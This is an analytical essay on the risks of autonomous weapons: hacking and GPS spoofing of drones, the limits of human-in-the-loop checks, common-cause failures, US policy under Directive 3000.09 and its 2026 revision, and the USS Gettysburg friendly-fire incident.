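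Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access, who might include a visitor touring a ship. All the systems were still in development, so their makers could fix them before troops received them. GAO described no test in which a team made a weapon fire on its own side.

Officials from some weapon programmes objected that the testers had received more information about the designs than an enemy would have. The test organisations replied that an enemy would have more time and money. One team had only 41 hours with its system. The tests did not cover counterfeit parts, and at least one team was not allowed to attack the contractor's network, so the results are a poor guide to the risk of tampering in the supply chain.

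One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test of its system, and a later test team used the uncorrected ones to take control of it. Programme officials blamed contractor error for the missed repairs.

### Progress since 2018

By 2021 the Pentagon had begun doing more cybersecurity testing during development, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that three of the five weapon programmes it examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. The Pentagon's own guidance warns, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." The Army published guidance on the problem in 2022. The Navy expects to finish its version, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028, about ten years after GAO's first review. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent to the Secretary of Defense in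 July, still lists the Navy's guidance as a priority.

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, meaning roughly that they could keep working under attack. Of the other six, four were not survivable and two were only partly so, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. In the previous nine years, DOT&E judged 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent.

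The improvement may be real, but twelve systems are too few to establish it. If they were a random sample, six out of twelve would be consistent with a true rate from about 21 to 79 percent. The office also assesses different systems each year, and some are easier to protect than others.

DOT&E also reports that the military's "red teams", which play the part of enemy hackers, are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Better defences probably explain some of this, but the office also says the teams need more resources, so some of the difficulty may come from weaker attackers. In nine missions during the year, teams tested whether they could physically enter secure facilities, and at several they found weaknesses that would have allowed a cyberattack to follow.

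For individual weapons, the public often learns only that a test took place. In May 2025 the Navy looked for cyber vulnerabilities in an upgraded long-range anti-ship missile, which flies to a starting point by GPS and then uses its own sensors to locate a ship. It planned to follow this with a simulated enemy attack on the missile's systems. DOT&E said it would put its assessment in a classified report.

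In 2025 the Pentagon cut its test office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 and 173 in 2025, so the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they didn't know. One gap they mentioned was electronic warfare, which includes jamming. GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings, though it did not identify a weapon that had.

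### When AI finds the flaws

By 2026, AI systems had become very good at finding flaws in software, and both attackers and defenders can use them. A weapon's owner starts with an advantage because it can search the complete program before anyone uses the weapon. An enemy may have only a captured unit, but that can still be useful, as the readable software in the wreckage of the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia showed.

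Fixing a flaw in a weapon's software takes much longer than finding it. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Testing matters because a faulty update to a missile could cause a disaster, rather than the nuisance it would cause in an email program. Some weapons must also return to particular places for updates.

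Suppose an AI system finds 60 serious flaws in a weapon's software, and the engineers can test five fixes a month. Fixing them all will take a year, and during that time an enemy with a similar AI system needs to find only one unfixed flaw.

Commercial and open-source software adds to the danger because an enemy can study it without capturing a weapon. When its makers publish a fix, they also reveal roughly where the flaw was. Attackers can use AI to work out the details while weapons containing the same software are still unpatched.

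Faster discovery should therefore help defenders most with new weapons, which developers can fix before they enter service. DOT&E wants to give red teams AI-enhanced tools, which might help a team find more flaws in the few days or weeks it usually has with a system. Older weapons are likely to become more vulnerable. GAO thought in 2018 that the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of systems designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity, and adding protection later is harder and more expensive.

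### Captured and diverted drones

In the best-established case outside tests, insurgents in Iraq intercepted unencrypted video from US drones. The US military discovered this in 2008, according to Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019). It probably needed until 2014 to encrypt the video from all its Predators and Reapers. The insurgents could see what the Americans were watching, but they could not steer the drones or fire their missiles. The crews could not detect the interception, because receiving a broadcast doesn't change it.

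In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that had been operating from Afghanistan. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iran had captured it by sending false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it had reached its home base.

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are very weak at ground level. A spoofer transmits stronger imitations, timed to match a different position. The civilian signals are public, which makes them easier to imitate than the encrypted military ones. UAS Vision's *Experts Sceptical About Iran’s GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170* explains that spoofing would have been relatively simple if the RQ-170 drone switched to the civilian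 signal when jamming blocked the military one. It is not publicly known whether the drone did this.

American experts were sceptical. Several said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* that Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical obstacles. Todd Humphreys, who studies GPS spoofing at the University of Texas, said that military drones have antennas on top, some of which can cancel out false signals. He also doubted the engineer's explanation of the damage to the drone's underside. WIRED interviewed him for *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), which concluded that the feat was much harder than Iran suggested but not implausible. Lawfare doubted the story and noted that an unnamed US official had called it "ludicrous".

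The American explanation is not convincing either. US officials blamed a malfunction, but the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone* (2011) that the aircraft didn't appear to have crashed or been shot down, and that its fail-safes should have brought it home. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more secure navigation, adds in *Drone Shoot Down* (2019) that the officials who denied the spoofing didn't explain how Iran got the drone. Several months after the capture, Humphreys took over a drone with false signals in a demonstration, which showed that the method can work but not that Iran had used it against a better-protected military drone.

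Iran certainly obtained the aircraft. It may have done so by spoofing, but this is unproven, since the claim rests mainly on one anonymous engineer from a government with good reason to boast.

If the engineer was telling the truth, the drone's safety feature probably helped the Iranians. In Lawfare's summary of his account, they cut the drone's link to its operators before changing its apparent position. A drone that has lost its link will often fly home by itself, and false navigation signals can lead it to another airfield instead. The Iranians would have combined jamming and spoofing with knowledge of how the drone was likely to behave.

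In 2019 an Iranian general said that Iran had controlled seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq. The Iranian news agency Fars published what it presented as a drone's video feed, followed by footage of a crash-landing and an airstrike on a drone. This is weak evidence of control, because the Iranians could have merely intercepted the feed, as the insurgents did in Iraq, and a drone may crash for many reasons.

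The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence that drones can be sent off course. Both armies jam radio and satellite signals, and Ukrainian forces have used false navigation signals to divert Russian attack drones. It is often hard to tell whether a drone followed a false signal or lost its way, so counts of spoofed drones are uncertain. A diverted drone usually misses its target, but its warhead may still come down on civilians or on the side that launched it.

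There is no publicly known case of an enemy hacking an autonomous weapon into firing on its owners. Scharre presents this as a risk but gives no real example. The lack of a public case is only modest evidence that such an attack is difficult, because armies would have reason to keep it secret and have used relatively few autonomous weapons so far.

### The operator's link as a weakness

The risk of hacking can also be an argument against keeping a person in the loop, on the view that the person makes the weapon less secure as well as slower. Someone who approves shots from a distance needs a radio link, so the weapon has to carry a receiver that accepts commands. An enemy who steals the encryption keys can send commands too. Without the keys, an enemy can still jam the link, and will probably do so where the fighting matters most. The operator's transmissions may also reveal his position.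 A weapon that stops accepting radio commands after launch has none of these problems.

Jamming is fairly easy because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If an operator's transmitter is 10 kilometres from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal will be about 100 times as strong when it reaches the drone. Engineers can reduce this advantage with directional antennas or by changing frequency rapidly. Encryption stops the enemy from imitating the operator, but it doesn't help against jamming because it doesn't make the operator's signal stronger.

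The objection is therefore strong on jamming, as ARI concedes, but weaker on hijacking. Removing the link stops an enemy from using it to take over the weapon, but the enemy can still try to alter the software before launch, tamper with parts, spoof the navigation or exploit patterns in the weapon's behavior.

Autonomy can also make a successful break-in more useful to the enemy, as Defense One's 2015 commentary pointed out. To use a hijacked remotely piloted drone, the enemy has to reproduce its controls and fly it. With an autonomous drone, the enemy only has to change its general orders, such as the area to search, and the drone will carry them out itself. So autonomy may reduce the number of successful hijackings but make each one more dangerous.

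Drone makers have responded to jamming by putting more of the guidance on board. In the simplest arrangement, the operator picks out a target on video and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight, when it is low and the link is most likely to fail. A person has still chosen the target, but nobody can call off the attack after the link is lost. The F-15E crew over Serbia could not have spared the church if they had lost the link to their weapon ten seconds before impact. A drone that searches for targets by itself doesn't need a link even to choose one, so the launch may be the last decision a person makes.

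### Keeping a human decision under jamming

One reply is to have a person approve the target before launch. The weapon then needs no link, and the approver may have more time to check. This works well for a bridge, but less well for anything that moves. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after twenty minutes, and something else may be in its place. Spoofing can also send the weapon to the wrong place after a person has approved the target. The weapon can guard against this by comparing its GPS position with a second source, such as motion sensors or a picture of the ground, and abandoning the attack if they disagree.

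Another reply is to replace the radio link with an optical fibre. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a fibre behind them, which carries video back to the operator and commands to the drone. A radio jammer can't interrupt this link, and an enemy can't seize it from a distance. The operator can also abort the attack until the last moment, which approval before launch doesn't allow. But the length of the fibre limits the drone's range, the reel adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break. The fibre also offers no protection if someone has hacked the operator's terminal.

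A weapon can also be designed to need an operator's permission to fire, so that it stops attacking by default when the link is lost. Defense One notes that a "kill switch", with which an operator orders a malfunctioning weapon to stop, works only if the link is working and the weapon still responds to commands. If the link is jammed, a weapon with a kill switch keeps attacking.

If a drone needs a human's approval to fire, the enemy can stop its attack by jamming the link. In an invented example, an army sends 100 drones against an armoured column and jamming cuts the links to 70. If those 70 hold their fire, only the other 30 attack. If they continue by themselves and choose the wrong object one time in ten, the army makes 63 more attacks on real targets and 7 on the wrong objects. A commander might accept that risk far behind enemy lines but not near a village or his own troops.

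What the weapon does instead of firing also matters. If it flies home, it relies on navigation that the enemy may have spoofed, as Iran claims to have done in 2011. If it lands at once, the enemy may capture it, and if it destroys itself in the air, it may endanger people below.

The objection about the link is therefore weak for a gun that defends a base, because its operator can connect to it by a short protected cable. It is much stronger for a drone hundreds of kilometres away or a vehicle under water, which a fibre usually won't reach. If the target can move, the military then has to choose between trusting an old approval, letting the weapon decide and giving up the shot.

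## How far one fault can spread, and what limits it

Letting a weapon decide for itself costs little if it can make only one mistake with one small warhead. It could cost an army a campaign if hundreds of copies make the same mistake and nobody can reach them. Scharre uses damage potential, the harm a failing weapon can do before someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition, to express the difference. It depends on five things:

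- Hazard: the harm one wrong attack can do, given the warhead, the kind of target and the surroundings. A weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only radars.
- Time to correction: how long the weapon goes on failing before someone stops it.
- Firing rate.
- Ammunition.
- Reach: the area in which the weapon can find something to attack.

### Counting the wrong shots

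Three of these, together with the number of weapons that have the fault, set an upper bound:

Wrong shots ≤ number of units × the smaller of (ammunition per unit) and (firing rate × time to correction)

Suppose an army has 20 identical launchers with 16 missiles each. A shared fault makes each one fire two missiles a minute, all at friendly aircraft. Supervisors need five minutes to notice and stop them.

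| Who can stop a launcher | Wrong shots per launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 320 |
| A supervisor, after five minutes | 10 | 200 |
| A crew that approves each shot and stops after the first wrong one | 1 | 20 |

The launchers run out of missiles after eight minutes, so a supervisor who takes longer than that to step in makes no difference. The gap between 200 and 20 arises because a supervised launcher keeps firing while people work out what is wrong, whereas one that needs approval does not fire. A supervisor who always reacted within 30 seconds, before the second shot, would also hold the total to 20.

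Real totals would usually be lower. The launchers can't hit 320 friendly aircraft if only a dozen are within reach, and a fault may need a rare combination of circumstances, as it did when a Patriot shot down the Tornado. But crews can reload, which raises the maximum. The figure of 20 assumes that each crew learns at once that its first shot was wrong. If a crew still sees the same false symbol after firing, it may well approve another shot, and the total then climbs back towards 320.

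The assumption that every shot is wrong matters most. If one shot in ten is wrong, at random, unsupervised launchers make about 32 wrong attacks and 288 right ones. If each crew stops for good after its first wrong shot, the expected totals fall to about 16 and 147. The crews prevent about 16 wrong attacks but give up about 141 right ones. They would do better to pause, find the fault and resume, but they may not have time during an attack. Stopping a weapon is therefore much more useful against a fault that makes every shot wrong than against one that affects only a few.

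### One faulty seeker in four weapons

A weapon's reach affects how much harm a fault can do, even when the warhead stays the same. Scharre compares four weapons that home in on enemy radars and supposes that all have the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for targets. Two of the four, both drones, were hypothetical when he wrote.

| Weapon | Wrong objects it can hit | What the operator can still do |
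|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | One, near the radar the operator chose | Fire no more of them |
| Harpy, which searches for over two and a half hours | One, anywhere in a wide area | Launch no more, but perhaps not recall those in the air |
| Drone that asks before each shot | One for each approval | Refuse the next shot |
| Drone that doesn't ask | As many as it has missiles | Nothing until it comes back |

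The Harpy stays in the air more than 30 times as long as the HARM, so it has far more chances to encounter an object it should not attack, though it can destroy only one object.

A drone that fires without human approval creates another danger that wouldn't appear in a count of wrong shots. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to destroy something, so nobody sends one on patrol. But a commander might well send a reusable drone to patrol a border in a crisis. If it fired by itself at a real enemy radar, it would hit the kind of object its designers intended, and it might start a war.

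### The same flaw in many weapons

The number of units multiplies everything else in the formula, but only if the units fail together. A common-cause failure is one flaw that makes many identical systems fail in the same way. Scharre's civilian example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's grid power, and its backup generators started as planned. The generators stood on low ground behind 30-foot flood walls, but the earthquake had also caused a tsunami of more than 40 feet, which disabled 12 of the 13. Having 13 generators protected the plant against mechanical breakdowns but did little to protect it against a flood.

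Suppose each of the 20 launchers has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are unrelated, one launcher fails about every five days, and all 20 practically never fail together. If the launchers share a flaw that appears on one day in a hundred, all 20 fail on that day and none fail on the other 99. Both cases average 20 launcher failures in 100 days, but a nearby crew can deal with one bad launcher much more easily than an army can deal with 20 at once.

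Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. He argues that the differences between people protect an army against this, because even if one soldier makes a terrible mistake, thousands of others are very unlikely to make exactly the same one.

This argument is more convincing for errors of judgement than for errors in shared information. At Nasiriyah, one false report led to at least eight air attacks, and a wrong entry in a target database can mislead every officer who uses it. People still have an advantage because they act on a false report one at a time, and somebody may contradict it before the next person acts. Scharre has no actual case of mass fratricide by autonomous weapons, so his argument concerns what could happen, not how often it does.

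The number of identical weapons is likely to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission includes rapidly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A cheap drone with one small warhead has a low damage potential, but 2,000 of them with the same flaw could make 2,000 wrong attacks, six times as many as the launchers in the example.

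An army can limit the spread by mixing designs. If ten of the launchers run one company's software and ten run another's, a coding error in either company's software leaves the other ten launchers working, and the bound falls from 320 to 160. The protection is partial because both companies may have trained their software on the same pictures.

### Normal accidents

Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains why good engineering may not remove such flaws. It applies to complex systems that are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure causes others before anyone can respond.

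The standard example of one fault spreading is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A seal leaked, and moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down, but the core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open, and its warning light failed. A third of the water in the core escaped.

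Much of this happened in only 13 seconds. The operators, who had about 2,000 alarms in their control room, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault would have been easy to fix by itself.

At two shots a minute, either delay would be long enough to empty every launcher in the example. But weapons are in one way easier to stop than reactors, because a crew can cut the power to a launcher without knowing what is wrong with it, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Scharre sees the approval of each shot as a way to loosen the coupling between one attack and the next.

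Some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it introduced a strict programme called SUBSAFE, which checks the design, materials, construction and testing of its submarines. By 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that whole armed forces could copy this, because the submarine service is small and unusually disciplined, and because the Soviet and Russian submarine fleets had far more accidents.

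SUBSAFE is good evidence that effort can make accidents rare. Perrow's theory is compatible with that, because it predicts only that accidents will happen eventually. That makes it a weak guide for a commander, who needs to know whether "eventually" means next month or in 200 years. The theory supports having some way to stop a weapon, but it can't show that a person must approve each shot.

### The flash crash

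Scharre also uses the 2010 stock-market crash to show how automated systems can fail together at a speed people can't match. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the crash began when a program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell. The owners of the high-speed programs that reacted to this sale couldn't have tested for it, because competing firms don't show each other their programs. Opposing armies don't either, so their autonomous weapons might also react to each other in ways neither side had tested.

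Other researchers dispute the regulator's account, and the crash probably had several causes. The analogy also has limits. Trading programs respond to each other's trades all day, whereas one launcher's firing doesn't trigger another's unless the two share data. An exchange can also cancel a mistaken trade, which is impossible with a missile that has hit. Scharre himself points out that markets have a regulator who can halt trading for everyone. War has no equivalent, so each army has to build its own ways of stopping.

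His comparison of an operator to stock-exchange circuit breakers also supports his argument less than he suggests, because circuit breakers trip automatically. They did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Perhaps weapons could use an automatic brake too.

### Could engineering replace the person?

Designers can test a weapon more, limit where, when and how often it fires, or build in an automatic shutdown.

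| Measure | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Faults that appear in the conditions tested | Rare combinations, and tricks the enemy hasn't used yet |
| Limit on area | Attacks outside a set zone | A friendly unit inside the zone, or false navigation signals |
| Limit on time | A fault that lasts beyond the set period | Wrong shots before time runs out |
| Limit on shots | Repetition beyond the set number, whatever the cause | The first wrong shots |
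| Automatic shutdown | Faults with a sign that software can measure | Faults that look like normal operation |

A system with only 30 conditions that can each be on or off has over a billion possible combinations, and testing one a second would take 34 years. Testers therefore take samples. If a weapon makes no mistakes in a series of realistic trials, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. To establish a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without an error.

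Even that may be too high a rate. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003. One error in 10,000 would mean 200 mistaken attacks in two million encounters. A simulator can easily produce 30,000 encounters, but only from situations its programmers thought of.

Experts can also disagree widely about the risk of rare failures, so a commander who is told that a weapon is safe should ask who made the estimate. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that NASA's estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which fits the engineers' estimate much better.

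Limits work even if nobody recognises the fault. If the launchers in the example switch themselves off after three minutes, the bound falls from 320 to 120. If each can fire only three missiles before a crew reauthorises it, the bound is 60 for each authorisation, compared with 200 for a supervisor who takes five minutes. Approving every shot is a shot limit of one, and an army can choose a higher limit where the danger to friendly forces is low.

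Limiting how many shots a launcher can fire on its own means missing some targets. If an enemy fires 100 missiles at once, 20 launchers limited to three shots each can stop at most 60 before their crews act. The enemy could also send cheap decoys to use up those shots.

An automatic shutdown can act faster than any crew. It might trigger when two sensors disagree, when a target enters a no-fire sector, or when a launcher reports far more enemies than intelligence predicted. If it then halted every launcher, it might prevent a second wrong shot. But the software needs some sign that the first shot was wrong, and Patriot had no sensor that could detect that it had destroyed a friendly aircraft. A shutdown program that relies on the same radar as the weapon may make the same error. An enemy who learns what triggers the shutdown can also use it to switch off the defence.

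The shutdown itself may fail. Scharre, crediting the safety researcher John Borrie, notes that a weapon that no longer obeys commands causes trouble even if it never fires. Like a minefield, it closes an area to its own side until it runs out of power or someone destroys it.

Scharre uses the term "fail-dangerous" for a compromise between holding fire and attacking freely when a weapon loses contact with its operators. The weapon attacks only targets that a person approved earlier, but it may use limited force to defend itself. It is likely to make fewer wrong attacks this way, though a stranded vehicle might still misidentify an approaching friendly patrol as an attacker.

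Engineering can therefore do much of what Scharre wants from a fail-safe. A simple shot limit achieves most of the reduction from 320 to 20 without any human judgement. A person adds most when nobody anticipated the fault, but only if they have enough time and information that the fault hasn't affected. The two measures work well together because a shot limit still holds when the operator isn't paying attention.

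### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 relies mainly on engineering and review. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who decides where and when to release an autonomous weapon may meet this requirement, depending on the weapon and the place.

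The directive requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing. Operators need clear information on what the weapon is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work.

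Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before troops receive them. Before the second approval, the developers must show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That speed affects how long a fault remains across a whole fleet, since a crew can stop one launcher but can't repair the fault in the others.

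The main exemption from this review covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify. Crews, often close by, can cut the power, but exempt weapons may also be the ones that fire fastest and leave the least time to correct an error. The testing rules still apply to them.

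The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. A section of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notification of such waivers.

The directive sets no maximum error rate, though it requires officials to set minimum thresholds for reliability. It lists limits on time and area but not on the number of shots, although its general phrase about other constraints might cover that. It also does not specifically address the combined harm that many identical weapons could do, the risk that worries Scharre most.

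### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The directive had never before had a fixed schedule for revision, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Annual reviews could help if they led to changes based on recent failures.

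The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Because the definition doesn't specify how quickly the correction must come, a weapon with a human on the loop could meet it, and so could the supervised launchers that made 200 wrong shots.

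The memorandum could either increase or reduce the risk of common-cause failure. It tells agencies to buy from diverse suppliers, which would tend to keep one company's error from spreading everywhere. It also tells them to share AI technologies across missions where possible, which would put the same model into more systems.

The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so outsiders can still examine only the 2023 version. It may have completed a revision without publishing it, but outsiders can't tell whether any new rules are looser or stricter.

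Sources disagree about the current policy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently removed the requirement for human judgement. The 2023 directive still contains that requirement, though, and a Pentagon official cited the directive as current policy in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official overstated the requirement by saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive expressly covers autonomous weapons, so this is true only if launching the weapon counts as being in the loop.

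Reliability also came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The company argued, in part, that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough for this use. A developer knows a good deal about how its own product fails, so the warning deserves some weight, but it is not a measured error rate for a weapon.

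### Objections in Congress

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire against American troops and allies. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including cases where the error began with software that recommends targets. He also asked whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons in their territory.

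Gallego's most original point is that a single wrong shot could limit where American forces can operate. They depend on other countries for bases and for permission to fly over them, and a host government might withdraw that permission if an autonomous weapon killed the country's soldiers or civilians. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a weapon into one such attack, even if it did little military damage. Gallego gave no example of an enemy trying this, and he asked whether the Pentagon had looked into it. But the reasoning is sound, and it exposes a gap in the launcher example. The 20 wrong shots that remain with a crew in the loop look like a small number, but that count doesn't reflect how much harm one of them could do.

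The Senate Armed Services Committee addressed some of the same concerns in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on June 10. The Arms Control Association says the text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The draft encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but it would write the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons, stop an engagement and take manual control, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets.

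These provisions would mostly shorten the time it takes to correct a fault. Like the directive, they require that a person be able to stop the weapon, but they don't require the weapon to wait for approval. The draft also makes the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

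The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful provision for judging the practical case, because armies mostly investigate mistakes that ended in a shot. If the record included every time an operator refused a wrong target, it could show how often operators prevent mistakes, a figure that is missing for the Patriot crews of 2003.

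## Why people in the loop let errors through

Investigators have looked closely at several cases in which operators approved an attack on the wrong target. In most of them somebody had the power to stop the attack but lacked something else. An effective check needs at least five things:

| Condition | What the person needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to look beyond the recommendation | The missile seems a minute away, or hundreds of targets are waiting |
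| Separate information | A source that the error hasn't affected | Everyone reads the same screen |
| Skill | The ability to read that information, and knowledge of how the machine tends to fail | Crews learn drills by rote, as Hawley found with Patriot |
| Authority to refuse | The power to say no, and confidence that superiors will accept it | A junior officer has doubts and keeps quiet |
| A reason to doubt | Some sign that the machine may be wrong this time | The machine has nearly always been right, or nobody mentions that part of it is broken |

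The check can be useless if even one of the five is missing. If each were present in 80 percent of engagements, independently of the others, all five would be present in only about a third (0.8^5).

Skills can fade without anyone deciding to give them up. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, said the targeting career field withered during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

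### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18F jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one of them. The Navy released a redacted investigation a year later. Its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the errors to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that sailors who see a mistake speak up and persist until someone listens.

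The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman, which were fighting Houthi forces in Yemen. Its crew had had little time to get used to working with the group. The ship had sailed with the others on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and the Navy had cut their planned exercise from ten days to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

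The cruiser's equipment was also unreliable. Its log recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the week before the shooting, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the redacted report. In the five hours before the shooting, the crew had to reset the IFF five times and did not report this to the strike group. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been getting worse for weeks. Marine Corps Times reports that it was down for about three hours that evening.

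The carrier's aircraft had just made the group's first attack on Houthi targets, and the Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Nobody from the Gettysburg had helped plan the raid. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters. During the battle, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defense. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to say so.

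As the last jets headed home, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information center, where the crew follows the air battle. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF had malfunctioned. At about the same time, the crew reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and the radar plane overhead also had a fault. People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

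Then two objects labelled "unknown" appeared on the screens, and the crew took them for cruise missiles. In Shukla's chronology, about a minute passed between detection and the first launch. Three people took part in the decision: the officer handling air defence, the tactical action officer and the captain. About 40 seconds later the ship fired again.

The crew of the leading jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, at first thought the missile was chasing a drone. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers picked them up. The pilot of the second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind.

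By then, someone had called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." A legal officer on the strike group's staff had noticed friendly symbols on what the cruiser's crew was calling a missile. But calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The staff's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation found the admiral commanding the group should have prevented the second shot.

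The group operated under "command by negation", which lets a subordinate act unless a superior forbids it. The captain was therefore in the loop for his own missiles, while the admiral was only on the loop and had less than a minute between the two shots to object.

The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The press accounts don't explain why. Somebody may have recognised the mistake, in which case the human check worked, or the aircraft may have moved out of danger first.

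### What the machine got wrong and what people could have known

The technical faults removed information that the crew would normally have had. Much of it was still available in other forms:

| What the equipment failed to show | What someone in the group knew or could have found out |
|---|---|
| The jets' IFF replies | The previous watch had seen the IFF fail repeatedly that evening |
| Reliable positions of friendly aircraft | Link 16 had been down for hours |
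| A continuous radar picture | The crew had reduced the radar's coverage for the helicopter |
| That the two objects were friendly | The carrier was expecting them, and the first had checked in to land |

The software failed to show that the jets were friendly, but it did not identify them as missiles. The crew themselves concluded that the unknown contacts were cruise missiles. Full radar coverage had returned only shortly before the shots, so the jets may have seemed to appear suddenly, as a low-flying missile would.

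An invented example shows how much the news of the IFF fault could have mattered. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile approach a ship. If the IFF identifies 99 percent of friendly aircraft, it leaves an average of 0.2 unidentified, and an unidentified object has about an 83 percent chance of being the missile. If the IFF misses half the aircraft, ten are unidentified and the chance falls to about 9 percent. The screen shows "unknown" in both cases, so only a person who knows the state of the equipment can tell them apart.

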